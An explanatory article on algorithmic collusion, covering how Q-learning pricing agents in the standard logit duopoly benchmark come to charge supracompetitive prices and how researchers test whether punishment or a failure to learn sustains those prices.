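# How Exploration, Discounting, Memory and Learning Rules Decide Whether Learning Agents Coordinate Against Outsiders

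## How separately trained agents come to price above the competitive level

Economists call it algorithmic collusion when competing sellers' pricing programs settle on higher prices than competition would produce, although the sellers have made no agreement and nobody told the programs to cooperate. These programs learn by reinforcement, which means that each one tries actions, observes the reward that follows and shifts toward the actions that have earned the most. When several such agents learn side by side, each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and they can settle into a pattern that benefits them all. That pattern may harm outsiders, a term for anyone who is affected by the agents' joint behaviour but is not one of the learning agents. When the agents are sellers, the outsiders are their customers.

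*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) starts from a lawsuit that the US Department of Justice brought against RealPage in August 2024, alleging that the company's pricing software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases across millions of apartments. The paper also cites German petrol stations, where margins rose in local duopolies once both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Causes are hard to study in real markets because firms seldom disclose how their software works. Most of the evidence on why learning agents raise prices therefore comes from simulated markets, especially the one that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls that market's demand model the standard benchmark of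 the field.

### The pricing game

Two sellers offer similar but not identical products. Every period both post a price at the same moment, and the game repeats without end. A unit costs 1 to make, each product has a quality of 2, and customers can also buy nothing. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / (e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1)

and seller 1's profit for the period is (p₁ − 1) · q₁. Economists call this logit demand. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for the option of not buying. The parameter μ, which is 0.25 in the benchmark, sets how attached customers are to one product: the smaller it is, the more of them a small price cut wins over.

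Two prices frame everything that follows. The competitive price is the price in the Nash equilibrium of the game played once, where neither seller gains by changing its price alone, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, put it at about 1.473. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both sellers would charge, is about 1.925. Any price or profit above the competitive level is supracompetitive, whatever the cause. The formulas give these payoffs per period, for a customer population of size one:

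| Prices | Profit, seller 1 | Profit, seller 2 | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| Both 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 | 0.327 |
| Seller 1 at 1.66, seller 2 at 1.925 | 0.412 | 0.200 | 0.458 |

The last row shows why high prices need explaining. If seller 2 charges the monopoly price, seller 1 earns the most in that period by undercutting to about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.337 to 0.412 and cuts seller 2's to 0.200. Seller 2 has the same incentive, so in a single round both end up charging 1.473 and earn less than if both had charged the monopoly price.

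The last column is what customers gain from the market: the value they get beyond what they pay. With logit demand it has a simple formula, which Tadigotla (2026) uses in *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*:

surplus = μ · ln(e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1)

A move from competitive to monopoly prices reduces customers' surplus by 0.388 per period, which is more than half of it, and raises the sellers' combined profit by 0.229. The remaining 0.159 is the lost value of purchases that no longer happen, since the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27 percent. These figures agree with those in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) for the same market with 100 buyers, where customer surplus is 71.5 at competitive prices and joint monopoly reduces total welfare by 13.7 percent.

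Harm to outsiders can be defined without reference to prices. Sivachandran and Paleja let w be a third party's welfare in one period and sum it over time, discounting later periods. They call the agents' behaviour collusive when this sum is below its level in the one-round Nash equilibrium and a scheme of punishments sustains the behaviour. With customers' surplus as w and a discount factor of 0.95, the sum is 14.3 at competitive prices and 6.5 at monopoly prices, so two sellers charging the monopoly price meet the first condition. The surplus figures cannot be used to tell whether they meet the second, because it concerns what causes the behaviour.

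The same training choices matter for bidders in advertising auctions, dealers quoting prices, and agents in the social dilemmas that machine learning researchers use to study cooperation, because these agents also learn from their own rewards while others learn alongside them. Cooperation among them is welcome when it affects nobody else, but it can also harm outsiders.

### How the agents learn

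Calvano and colleagues gave both sellers the same algorithm, Q-learning, which works on a table of numbers. Each row is a situation and each column is a price. The entry Q(s, a) is the seller's running estimate of its total discounted profit if it charges price a in situation s and its highest-rated price in every later period. The table needs a finite number of columns, so the sellers choose from 15 equally spaced prices, from about 1.43 (just below competitive) to about 1.97 (just above monopoly). The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period, so each seller's table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

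A period goes like this. The agent looks up the row for last period's prices. With probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks one of the 15 prices at random; otherwise it charges the price with the highest entry in the row. It collects a profit π, and the two prices just charged become the new situation s′. Then it revises a single entry, the one for the price it charged:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

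The term in square brackets is the new estimate. It adds the profit just earned to the largest entry in the new row, multiplied by the discount factor δ because the profit that entry estimates starts a period later. The learning rate α sets how far the updated entry moves from the old estimate toward the new one. All other entries stay the same.

Take a first update from the benchmark, with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. Both sellers charged 1.93 last period. Seller 1 now tries 1.66 while seller 2 repeats 1.93, and seller 1 earns 0.413. Its entry for 1.66 started at 6.153, and the best entry in the new row, the one for 1.58, stands at 6.278. The revised entry is

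0.85 × 6.153 + 0.15 × (0.413 + 0.95 × 6.278) = 6.187

A very profitable undercut has raised the rating of undercutting by 0.034. Of the new estimate of 6.38, 5.96 comes from the value of the next situation and the rest from immediate profit. If seller 2 tends to answer an undercut with a low price, the entries in the row that follows an undercut will fall over many visits. Because the estimate depends mostly on them, the rating of the undercut will fall too. If seller 2 does not react, this cause of decline is absent.

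Nothing in this procedure refers to cooperation, and the designer influences it through the learning rate, the discount factor δ and the exploration decay β. At δ = 0.95, a constant profit stream is worth twenty times one period's profit, so the agent gives future profits heavy weight. The exploration decay sets how fast random pricing dies out under the schedule ε = e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues mostly use β = 4 × 10⁻⁶. At that rate, an agent still prices at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, 14 percent after 500,000 and 2 percent after a million, and it visits each entry of the table about 20 times through random choice alone.

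Memory length, k, is the number of past rounds that define a situation. It is 1 in the benchmark, and an agent with k = 0 has a table with a single row. Finally, the designer must choose the table's initial values. The benchmark uses the discounted profits that each price would earn against a rival who always chose at random, which is how the rival behaves at first. The values 6.153 and 6.278 in the example were calculated this way.

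A single Q-learner in a fixed environment has been proved to converge to the right table of values under certain conditions. The proof fails with two learners because each seller's environment contains the other, whose behaviour drifts as it explores and learns. An estimate that was right 50,000 periods ago may be wrong now. Researchers therefore had to run the two learners together to find out whether they would settle down, and at what prices.

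### What the benchmark agents do

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions with independent random draws. They stopped a session once the best-rated price in every row of both tables had stayed the same for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after an average of more than 1.5 million periods, according to their online appendix.

To compare outcomes they rescale profit. The profit gain is

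Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means competition and 1 means full joint monopoly. The average over the 1,000 sessions was 0.849, with a standard deviation of 0.112. Other combinations of learning rate and exploration decay gave averages between 0.70 and 0.90. The agents did not all find the same arrangement. In 64 percent of sessions both prices came to rest, more often than not at two different levels, and in the remainder the sellers cycled, usually between two pairs of prices.

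The result holds under several changes to the market. Calvano and colleagues report a profit gain of 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, although each extra seller also enlarges the table, so each cell is explored less. The gain was 0.77 when the products were perfect substitutes, and 0.70 with 100 possible prices instead of 15. It fell below 0.60 when one seller entered and left the market at random.

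Zero is a slightly too strict benchmark for the headline number, because the competitive price of 1.473 is not on the grid, and sellers who rounded it up would already show a gain of about 0.12. Learning is also slow. If each period lasted five minutes, 1.5 million periods would take about fourteen years. The agents begin to raise prices well before they settle, and a firm could do much of the training in simulation, but two untrained programs should not be expected to reach these prices within days.

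A profit gain of 0.85 also overstates the harm to outsiders. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained 1,024 pairs of agents in the same game, with a fixed budget of 2 million periods. Their price index, which applies the same rescaling to prices, averaged 0.668. This result is much the same as Calvano's, because an index of 0.668 corresponds to a price of about 1.775, and two sellers who both charge that price earn 0.322 each, a profit gain of 0.87. Profit is nearly flat close to the monopoly price, so sellers can take most of the available profit while charging well below it. At a price of 1.775, their customers keep a surplus of 0.445. They have lost 0.270, or about 70 percent of the 0.388 they would lose under full monopoly, which is close to the price index and well below the profit gain.

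Tadigotla measured the effect on outsiders, in this case customers, directly by training Q-learners with the same costs and demand but a coarser grid of prices. Customer surplus averaged 0.549 over 60 markets, whereas it would have been about 0.69 at 1.50, the competitive price on that grid. The smaller loss is unsurprising because training lasted only 150,000 periods, but customers were still worse off than under competitive pricing.

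### An earlier result that punishment cannot explain

None of this explains why the sellers stopped undercutting each other. Calvano and colleagues argue that each learned to expect retaliation, but an older experiment shows why that explanation needs checking.

Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, had their agents choose quantities instead of prices. In a Cournot market the price falls as total output rises (here, 40 minus the total, with a unit cost of 4), so sellers who want a higher price must produce less. Two sellers produce 24 units between them in the one-round Nash equilibrium and 18 under joint monopoly. Agents with one period of memory and a discount factor of 0.9 produced 19.6 units on average, a profit gain of 0.83, which resembles the result in the pricing game. Waltman's 2011 thesis, *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for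 Modeling Bounded Rationality*, also reports these results.

But agents with the same memory and a discount factor of zero, who cared only about the current period, produced 20.8. Agents with no memory produced between 20.8 and 22.8 depending on their learning rate, a profit gain of between 0.31 and 0.74. Both kinds of agent held back output, even though an agent without memory cannot retaliate, because it cannot know that its rival overproduced last period, and an agent that ignores the future has no reason to fear retaliation. Calvano and colleagues say that such agents restrict output even more than far-sighted agents with memory do. At a common learning rate of 0.5, the thesis's results support this claim for markets of four or five firms but contradict it for markets of two.

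Waltman and Kaymak were able to prove what happens in a simplified version with two sellers, two output levels and no memory. The chance that an agent tries its lower-rated action shrinks exponentially with the gap between the two ratings divided by T, a "temperature" that falls over time. Suppose each seller chooses between producing 12 units, the Nash quantity, and 10. Each earns 144 if both produce 12, and 160 if both produce 10. If they choose differently, the larger producer earns 168 and the smaller 140.

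If both sellers start by producing 12, each rates 12 near 144 and 10 near 140, a gap of 4. A seller who tries 10 alone earns 140, so its rating for 10 stays near 140. If both happen to try 10 in the same period, each earns 160, and with a learning rate above 0.2 that one experience makes 10 the better-rated choice. The chance that both try 10 at once is roughly e^(−4/T) squared, or e^(−8/T). Once both produce 10, the gap between the ratings is about 16, and leaving takes at least one experiment, which has a chance of about e^(−16/T). As T falls, leaving low output becomes far rarer than reaching it, so the pair spends nearly all its time at low output, without any threat.

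The argument depends on that exploration rule. When the chance of experimenting is fixed instead of depending on the ratings, the simulations Waltman describes mostly end at the Nash quantity. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) attribute the 2008 result to exploration that faded too quickly for the agents to learn properly.

High profits can therefore come from agents that could have learned to punish and from agents that had no means of doing so. The difference matters in practice because making the agents better learners can help customers if sellers keep prices high only because they never discovered that undercutting pays. But if a credible threat of retaliation keeps prices high, better learners may just become better at making the threat. Researchers disagree about which explanation applies to the benchmark agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced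 the price war that follows a forced undercut and still concluded that no punishment mechanism caused it.

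## Telling punishment from failure to learn

Economists call collusion genuine when a threat of retaliation keeps prices high, and spurious when prices stay high because the agents have never learned that undercutting is profitable. More descriptive names are punishment-backed coordination and failure to undercut.

More exploration can fix a failure to learn to undercut, and so can updates that also revise the values of prices the agent did not charge. When coordination rests on punishment, the designer has to weaken the threat, for instance by hiding rivals' past prices or by penalising retaliation, as Sivachandran and Paleja propose. Calvano and colleagues argue that the distinction also matters legally. They expect firms to soon drop programs that grossly fail to optimise, so antitrust authorities could ignore them. But a firm has little reason to replace a program that earns close to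 monopoly profit, even if the program fails to optimise.

A tester cannot tell punishment from failure to learn just by checking what an agent observes. An agent without memory cannot retaliate, but Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found agents that ignored their rivals' prices and still sustained high prices through self-punishment, in which an agent's own price cut leads it into a costly period of low prices. The tester therefore has to experiment on trained agents. Most of these experiments freeze the agents' policies by switching off learning and exploration.

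### Forcing a price cut

The usual starting point is the test that Calvano and colleagues ran on their benchmark agents. They let a trained pair settle at its usual prices, then forced one agent to charge, for a single period, whatever price earned the most against its rival's current price. The rival followed its learned policy throughout, and the forced agent returned to its own policy in the next period. They compared that agent's discounted profit with what it would have earned without the price cut.

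In sessions where both agents had settled at 1.78, when one agent cut its price by any amount, the other lowered its own by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. The agent that cut first lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average. Across all starting prices, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases, and prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The agents never learned to punish a cut forever. Calvano and colleagues explain that random experiments would have triggered permanent punishment early in training and trapped both agents in it.

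They point to two further signs of punishment. One is overshooting. After a small price cut, both agents lower their prices further in the next period, including the agent that made the cut, even though its rival's last price was high. They argue that a system merely drifting back to rest after a disturbance should not do this, whereas an agent expecting a price war would. The other sign is that pairs that respond more harshly to cuts also earn more, with a correlation of 0.76 across combinations of learning rate and exploration decay. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because in their figures the rival responds to the deepest cut with an average price between 1.53 and 1.60, whatever the starting price, so a pair that starts higher has further to fall.

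The test can at least come out negative. Calvano and colleagues, replying to critics in 2023, also trained agents with optimistic initial values, meaning starting estimates above any achievable payoff. Agents with no memory, or almost no concern for the future, kept prices high, but none punished a forced price cut. More recently, Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, applied the test to agents built from neural networks and found that learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of cases.

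Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 trained pairs and got the published pattern. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs returned to their old prices or cycle, after 4.7 periods on average. The price cut gained 0.035 in the period it happened and lost 0.208 afterwards, and it was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. Both sides of the debate therefore accept that the price war happens, but they disagree about what causes it and whether it keeps prices high.

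### A price war with no equilibrium behind it

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that the same pattern can come from agents who are not deterring each other. They reduced the benchmark game to two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. With one period of memory, a strategy is then a list of four instructions, one for each pair of prices the sellers might have charged last time. That gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs, few enough to check them all.

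They define a collusive equilibrium as a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other and that contain a reward and a punishment. Each seller keeps its price high if both prices were high and lowers it if the other seller undercut. Two strategies meet this definition when both sellers use them. Under grim trigger, a seller charges the high price only if both sellers did so last period, so a single cut ends cooperation for good. Under win-stay-lose-shift, a seller charges the high price if both sellers' last prices matched and the low price otherwise, so the punishment lasts one period before prices return to high.

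The counterexample uses two other strategies. Both firms charge the low price after a period in which firm 1 undercut firm 2, and the high price after any other period. If firm 1 is forced to undercut once, it earns 0.368 in that period instead of 0.3375. In the next period both firms charge the low price and earn 0.223 each, and then both return to the high price. Firm 1 loses money overall at any discount factor above 0.265. This matches the benchmark pattern in every respect, yet the strategies are not in equilibrium, because firm 2 could undercut forever without any response from firm 1 and earn 9 percent more.

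The forced cut is still a useful test, because a more careful tester would catch this case by forcing firm 2 to cut as well. Firm 2's cut is profitable and starts no price war. The example is therefore a good reason to test both agents in every pair and to look at each pair separately instead of at averages, which den Boer and colleagues also criticize.

Their simulations are harder to dismiss. Of 1,000 training runs with two prices, 41 percent ended in win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4 percent in grim trigger and 3.6 percent with both firms always charging the low price. The other 53 percent ended in strategies that were not an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so at least two fifths of the high pricing came from pairs outside the punishing equilibria.

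The 41 percent is also evidence against the sceptics' view, because it shows that Q-learning can find a punishing rule. Win-stay-lose-shift was almost absent until the exploration rate fell below 0.29, where it becomes an equilibrium, and then it spread. But an agent in this game has only four situations to learn about, compared with 225 in the benchmark. The number of possible strategy pairs in the benchmark has 530 digits, so nobody can check them all.

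### Forcing a price rise

den Boer and colleagues called for tests with price rises as well as cuts. In the benchmark market, Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars follow rises too. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this by forcing one agent up to the monopoly price of 1.925. The rival responded by dropping below its usual price in 960 of 1,024 pairs, from about 1.78 to about 1.51 on average, and then both prices returned as they had after a cut.

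A seller has no obvious reason to deter a rival from raising its price. If both charge 1.775 and one raises its price to 1.925, the other's profit for the period rises from 0.322 to 0.396, yet the seller that gained responds by starting a price war.

Calvano and colleagues answer that grim trigger punishes any departure from the agreed price, including a price rise, so the behaviour is still genuine collusion. They do find it "puzzling" that agents with no understanding of the market should arrive at such a rule by trial and error. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can contain such a rule, but they also found agents that settled on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalised departures from those. Those penalties were not protecting high profits. Punishment therefore remains possible, but a price war is much weaker evidence for it, because the same response follows whether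 the partner has gained or lost by changing its price.

### Why prices return

Once learning and exploration are turned off, each period's prices determine the next period's. Two frozen policies therefore produce a fixed sequence of prices from each of the 225 possible starting pairs. Because the number of pairs is finite, every sequence eventually settles on a single pair or a repeating cycle. That pair or cycle is called an attractor, and the starting pairs that lead to it are its basin.

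Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed every route for every trained pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, or 89 percent, all 225 starting points led to a single attractor. Such a pair will return to its usual prices after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance, because every starting point leads back to them. Calvano and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2020, with 92 percent of sessions returning from every possible starting point, and took it as evidence that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

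To test how much of this behavior came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso built a control group of 1,024 pairs whose tables held random numbers in the same range as the trained ones. These untrained pairs still returned to exactly the same price after 70.4 percent of forced cuts, compared with 99.2 percent for trained pairs. They took 14.1 periods on average to return, compared with 5.1 for trained pairs, and had 3.4 attractors per pair, compared with 1.1. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, and it places the attractor at higher prices. But because untrained pairs also return after most cuts, a return alone is weak evidence of strategy.

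A single attractor is not evidence against punishment either. Two sellers playing win-stay-lose-shift return to the high price from all four starting points, and den Boer and colleagues count that pair as a collusive equilibrium. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) maps the routes of trained pairs in a related pricing game and finds one high-price attractor, with most routes passing through a very low-price point. It concludes from this pattern that the agents have learned to reward and punish.

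The attractor does not explain why prices are so low on the way back. A rival responding at random would charge 1.70 on average, and trained rivals charge well below that. Lambin (2024), in *Less than meets the eye*, offers an explanation that involves no threat. Agents form their estimates while everyone is experimenting, and estimates that are wrong for later play persist because agents stop revisiting them. In the benchmark, the best price against a rival who chooses at random is 1.58. An agent pushed into a situation it has rarely seen since the early periods would therefore tend to charge about 1.58, which is close to the observed response and would look like punishment. This would also explain why agents respond the same way to price rises and cuts, and why both agents charge low prices together after a small cut. Calvano and colleagues can reply that the 20 or so random visits to each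 entry reduce the weight of its initial value to 3 percent. But most of those visits also happened while the rival was pricing largely at random.

### Partners that punish and policies built to punish

Another way to test whether a threat works is to pair the agent with a partner that is certain to punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their 2,048 frozen agents with a scripted grim-trigger partner, which kept to a cooperative price until the agent undercut it and then charged the competitive price forever. They had to start both sides at the cooperative price because, from a random starting price, the partner would have treated the agent's first price as a betrayal and charged the competitive price from then on.

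Within four periods, 1,577 agents, or 77 percent, had undercut the partner, and they never regained cooperation. The price index averaged 0.155 against nine scripted partners, and reached only 0.22 even against a partner that always charged the monopoly price. The agents have no general ability to recognise threats and adjust to them. However, a frozen agent cannot learn about a new partner, so the result does not rule out that it had learned to expect punishment from the partner it trained with.

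The same paper compares each agent's reactions with the best one-period reply to its rival's last price. The rank correlation averages 0.18 and ranges from −0.70 to 0.84 across agents. This is weaker evidence than the grim-trigger result, because a good punishment need not maximize profit in the period when an agent carries it out.

A table of 225 rows can hold the kind of punishing rule that the audit looked for. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed this by writing two such rules by hand into tables of that size. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and cooperates otherwise. The other does the same but keeps charging the competitive price once it has started, using its own last price as the record that punishment is under way. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods and then stopped, the first rule punished for exactly five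 periods and the second never stopped. This test does not show whether Q-learning could find such a rule among so many possibilities.

### Separating the partners

A rematching test pairs agents that trained in separate runs. If each agent has learned a strategy for keeping prices high, the new pairs should keep them high too.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso randomly rematched agents 2,000 times with learning off, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53 instead of 1.78. The index still fell to 0.138 when the rematched agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. So the agents had learned incompatible ways of returning to a price, as well as different prices to charge.

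Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, had found the same collapse with 20 possible prices. Their agents reached profit gains of 0.70 to 0.87 with the partners they trained with, but fell to competitive play on average with strangers, however long the new pair played. When the stranger also had different costs, the profit gain dropped by 72 percent on average. The researchers attribute the collapse to overfitting, meaning that each agent has tuned its policy to one partner's behavior. Coordination could survive a change of partner when agents could see only their own last price, which forced them to rely on simpler patterns.

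High prices return if rematched agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues rematched their trained agents without further exploration, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20 and then rose again. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit, and turning exploration back on restored the original level. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that profits recovered when rematched agents kept updating, but judged the recovery too slow to be feasible in a real market. A program trained in a simulator may therefore do customers little harm when it first meets an unfamiliar rival, but more if both keep learning.

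The collapse does not prove that there was no punishment, though it is sometimes taken as proof. Many different punishments can support the same high price, and two agents that learned different ones will respond wrongly to each other's moves. Calvano and colleagues called coordination almost completely specific to the pair and saw no conflict between this and their account of punishment. Rematching does show that a tester cannot judge a single agent by how it behaves with the partner it trained with.

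### Looking for the best deviation

All of these tests examine behaviour from which one has to infer incentives. It is also possible to calculate the incentives directly. Freeze the partner's policy, and the agent faces an ordinary decision problem with 225 situations, which a computer can solve exactly. If f(s) is the price the partner charges in situation s, the most the agent can earn from there on is

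V*(s) = max over a of [π(a, f(s)) + δ · V*(a, f(s))]

where a is the agent's price and the pair (a, f(s)) becomes the next situation. The best-response gain is the percentage by which V* exceeds what the agent earns by carrying on as before. It takes the partner's reactions fully into account, so any real deterrent would show up as a gain of zero.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average gain of 17.5 percent, with a median of 16.2 and a maximum of 93.7. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already doing the best they could against their partner, and both agents were doing so in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

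These pairs had trained for a fixed time, with the starting prices reset at random every 10,000 periods, so unfinished training could have explained the result. Five more pairs therefore trained without resets until they met the original stopping rule. The average gain fell to 10.4 percent. A single cut was unprofitable in all five pairs, as before, and four of the five agents tested undercut the grim-trigger partner. The drop suggests that longer training removes part of the available gain, though five pairs are too few to estimate the average precisely. The agents were still missing a large gain, about 10 percent of discounted profit.

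This seems to conflict with the 2020 results. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, both agents played a best response in the situations they reached, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2 percent. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained agents.

The two results are compatible if they concern different deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 2020 calculation as a test of whether an agent could gain by changing one price and then returning to its old policy. The 2020 paper's description fits this reading because it mentions solving a system of linear equations. The value of following a fixed policy solves such a system, but the equations for the value of the best plan are nonlinear because each contains a maximum.

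An invented example shows how a planned series of prices can be profitable even when a single deviation is not. Two agents normally charge 1.93. If one cuts its price to 1.66, both then charge 1.47, following their policies, before returning to 1.93. But suppose the partner's table has a flaw in a part that the pair never visits. If the first agent charges 1.58 instead of 1.47 during the price war, the partner moves to 1.89 and stays there as long as the first agent charges 1.66.

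| Period | One cut, then the old policy | Profit | Planned deviations | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.66 against 1.93 | 0.413 | 1.66 against 1.93 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 1.47 against 1.47 | 0.222 | 1.58 against 1.47 | 0.212 |
| 3 onwards | 1.93 against 1.93 | 0.337 | 1.66 against 1.89 | 0.399 |
| Discounted total (δ = 0.95) | | 6.72 | | 7.81 |

The agent earns 6.75 if it never deviates. The single cut earns a little less, so the deterrent counts as successful under the forced-cut test. But the plan earns 16 percent more than never deviating.

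This is consistent with the theorem that, in a game with discounting, no plan of deviations is profitable if no single deviation is profitable in any situation. The theorem's condition covers every situation, including those the pair never reaches. Calvano and colleagues found that their agents very rarely met this stricter condition, with an average loss of 1.8 percent per agent when they counted all situations. A plan can pass through many such mistakes in a row, so avoiding a small loss at each step can add up to a large gain.

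Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the trained pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent has correct beliefs about what happens in normal play but never tests its beliefs about anything else. In the example, the agent would have to charge 1.58 during a price war to discover its partner's flaw, and it never does so once exploration has ended. On this account, prices stay high because no agent tries the profitable deviations.

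This describes the benchmark agents better than either pure explanation does. The partner's reaction makes a single price cut unprofitable, so it may have helped to steer agents away from cutting during training. But it does not make high prices the best choice, which a punishment scheme in the economists' sense must do. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept this, calling the deterrence incomplete. Their calculation also assumes the deviating agent has complete knowledge of a partner that never adapts. A real learner would have to find the profitable plan by trial and error, and a partner that was still learning might make the plan unprofitable before the learner found it.

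Other researchers distinguish punishment from failure to learn differently. Lambin attributes both the high prices and the apparent punishments to simultaneous experimentation and sees no causal link between them. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria but objects that this takes far too long to matter to the firm. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with δ = 0.95, everything after the first 165 periods contributes less than 0.1 percent of the discounted profit the firm is supposed to maximise, whereas the agents need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, call the identification of collusion among learning agents "far from settled". The audit has narrowed the question considerably for one algorithm in one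 market at one discount factor. Its exact calculations require a table small enough to enumerate, but its tests using a price rise, scripted partners and rematching also work on neural-network agents.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Forced one-period cut, on each agent in turn | Whether the partner's reaction makes a single cut unprofitable | Whether a longer plan of deviations would pay |
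| Forced price rise | Whether the reaction is specific to undercutting | That punishment is absent, since grim trigger also reacts to rises |
| Counting attractors, with random policies as a control | How much of the return to high prices is due to training | Whether the low prices on the way back deter anyone |
| Scripted partner that punishes | Whether an agent respects threats from partners in general | Whether its own training partner deterred it |
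| Hand-built punishing policies | Whether the agent's table can hold a punishing rule | Whether learning would find that rule |
| Rematching with learning off | Whether coordination survives a change of partner | Whether punishment sustained it in the original pair |
| Rematching with learning on | How quickly new pairs restore high prices | How much the old policies contributed to the recovery |
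| Best-response gain | Whether each agent is doing the best it can against its partner's frozen policy | Whether a learner would find the better plan, or how a partner that is still learning would respond |

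## Choosing how agents explore

An agent that updates its value estimate only for the price it just charged must undercut to learn how profitable undercutting is. Once it rates a high price best, it undercuts only when it explores. The designer chooses how much the agent explores in total, whether it explores at random or by a fixed rule, and whether it ever stops exploring. Studies that seem to disagree about exploration often differ in which of these choices they varied.

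### How much exploration

Calvano and colleagues trained their benchmark sellers under 10,000 combinations of settings, pairing 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 values of the exploration decay β up to 2 × 10⁻⁵. The average profit gain ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. It was usually highest where agents explored a lot and revised their estimates slowly, although exploring too much or revising too slowly lowered it again.

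They chose the upper limit on β by calculating how often random choice alone brings an agent to a given entry of its table. With n sellers, m prices and k periods of memory, the expected number of visits is

ν = (m − 1)^n / (m^(kn+n+1) · [1 − e^(−β(n+1))])

In the benchmark (n = 2, m = 15, k = 1), such a visit takes three random draws: both sellers' prices last period, which select the row, and the agent's own price now. The chance that all three are random is about ε³, and adding this up over an endless run gives 1/(1 − e^(−3β)), or roughly 1/(3β). Three random prices match a given entry once in 15³ = 3,375 times. The remaining factor, (14/15)² or 0.87, seems to allow for random draws that land on the price the agent would have charged anyway. At β = 4 × 10⁻⁶ the result is

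ν = 196 / (759,375 × 0.000012) = 21.5

| Exploration decay β | Random visits per entry | ε after 100,000 periods | Periods until ε reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 | 14% | 230,000 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.6 | 37% | 461,000 |
| 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 21.5 | 67% | 1,151,000 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 430 | 98% | 23,000,000 |

The last two columns follow from the schedule ε = e^(−βt). Calvano and colleagues report 14 percent for β = 10⁻⁵ after 100,000 periods, but that is the value for β = 2 × 10⁻⁵. In a replication at β = 10⁻⁵, the midpoint of their grid, agents should still be pricing at random 37 percent of the time at that stage.

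An entry's random visits depend on ε³, so most of them happen early. For any β, nine tenths occur before ε falls to 0.46. A slower schedule therefore gives an agent more experience of each situation, but most of that experience still comes while its rival is picking about half or more of its prices at random.

The row for the pair's usual prices is an exception, since the pair keeps coming back to it. When ε reaches 1 percent in the benchmark, each agent still has about 2,500 random choices ahead of it. If the pair has settled by then, the agent will try each of the 15 prices from its usual row well over a hundred times. But it will try a particular sequence of two prices it does not favour only if it draws both at random in successive periods, which is expected to happen 0.06 times over the same stretch. This would explain why Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a single price cut, which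 the agents had tested many times, nearly always lost money, while a planned series of prices, which they had almost never tested, paid well.

Within the grid, exploration affected how well agents optimised more than how much they earned. When exploration faded fast, at least one agent often failed to play a best response in the situations the pair reached. Yet across the grid, the correlation between how often both agents played best responses and the profit gain was only 0.12. Even in the corner with the least learning (α = 0.025, β = 2 × 10⁻⁵), where an entry keeps 90 percent of its initial value after four visits, the profit gain was at least 0.70. A designer therefore cannot infer from high profits whether the agents explored enough to optimise well.

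Results from markets with more sellers suggest more clearly that exploration can hurt customers. At the benchmark's β, the formula gives 1.0 random visits per table entry with three sellers and 0.05 with four, so the four-seller agents never tried most entries at random. When Calvano and colleagues slowed the decay of exploration for three sellers and lowered the learning rate to match, the profit gain rose from 0.64 to about 0.75, and more sessions ended in equilibrium play.

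### Random experiments and optimistic starts

Optimistic initial values make an agent explore without any randomness. Each price the agent tries earns less than its estimated value, so the estimate falls and the agent moves on to a price it has tried less. It stops exploring when the estimates have fallen to the actual payoffs.

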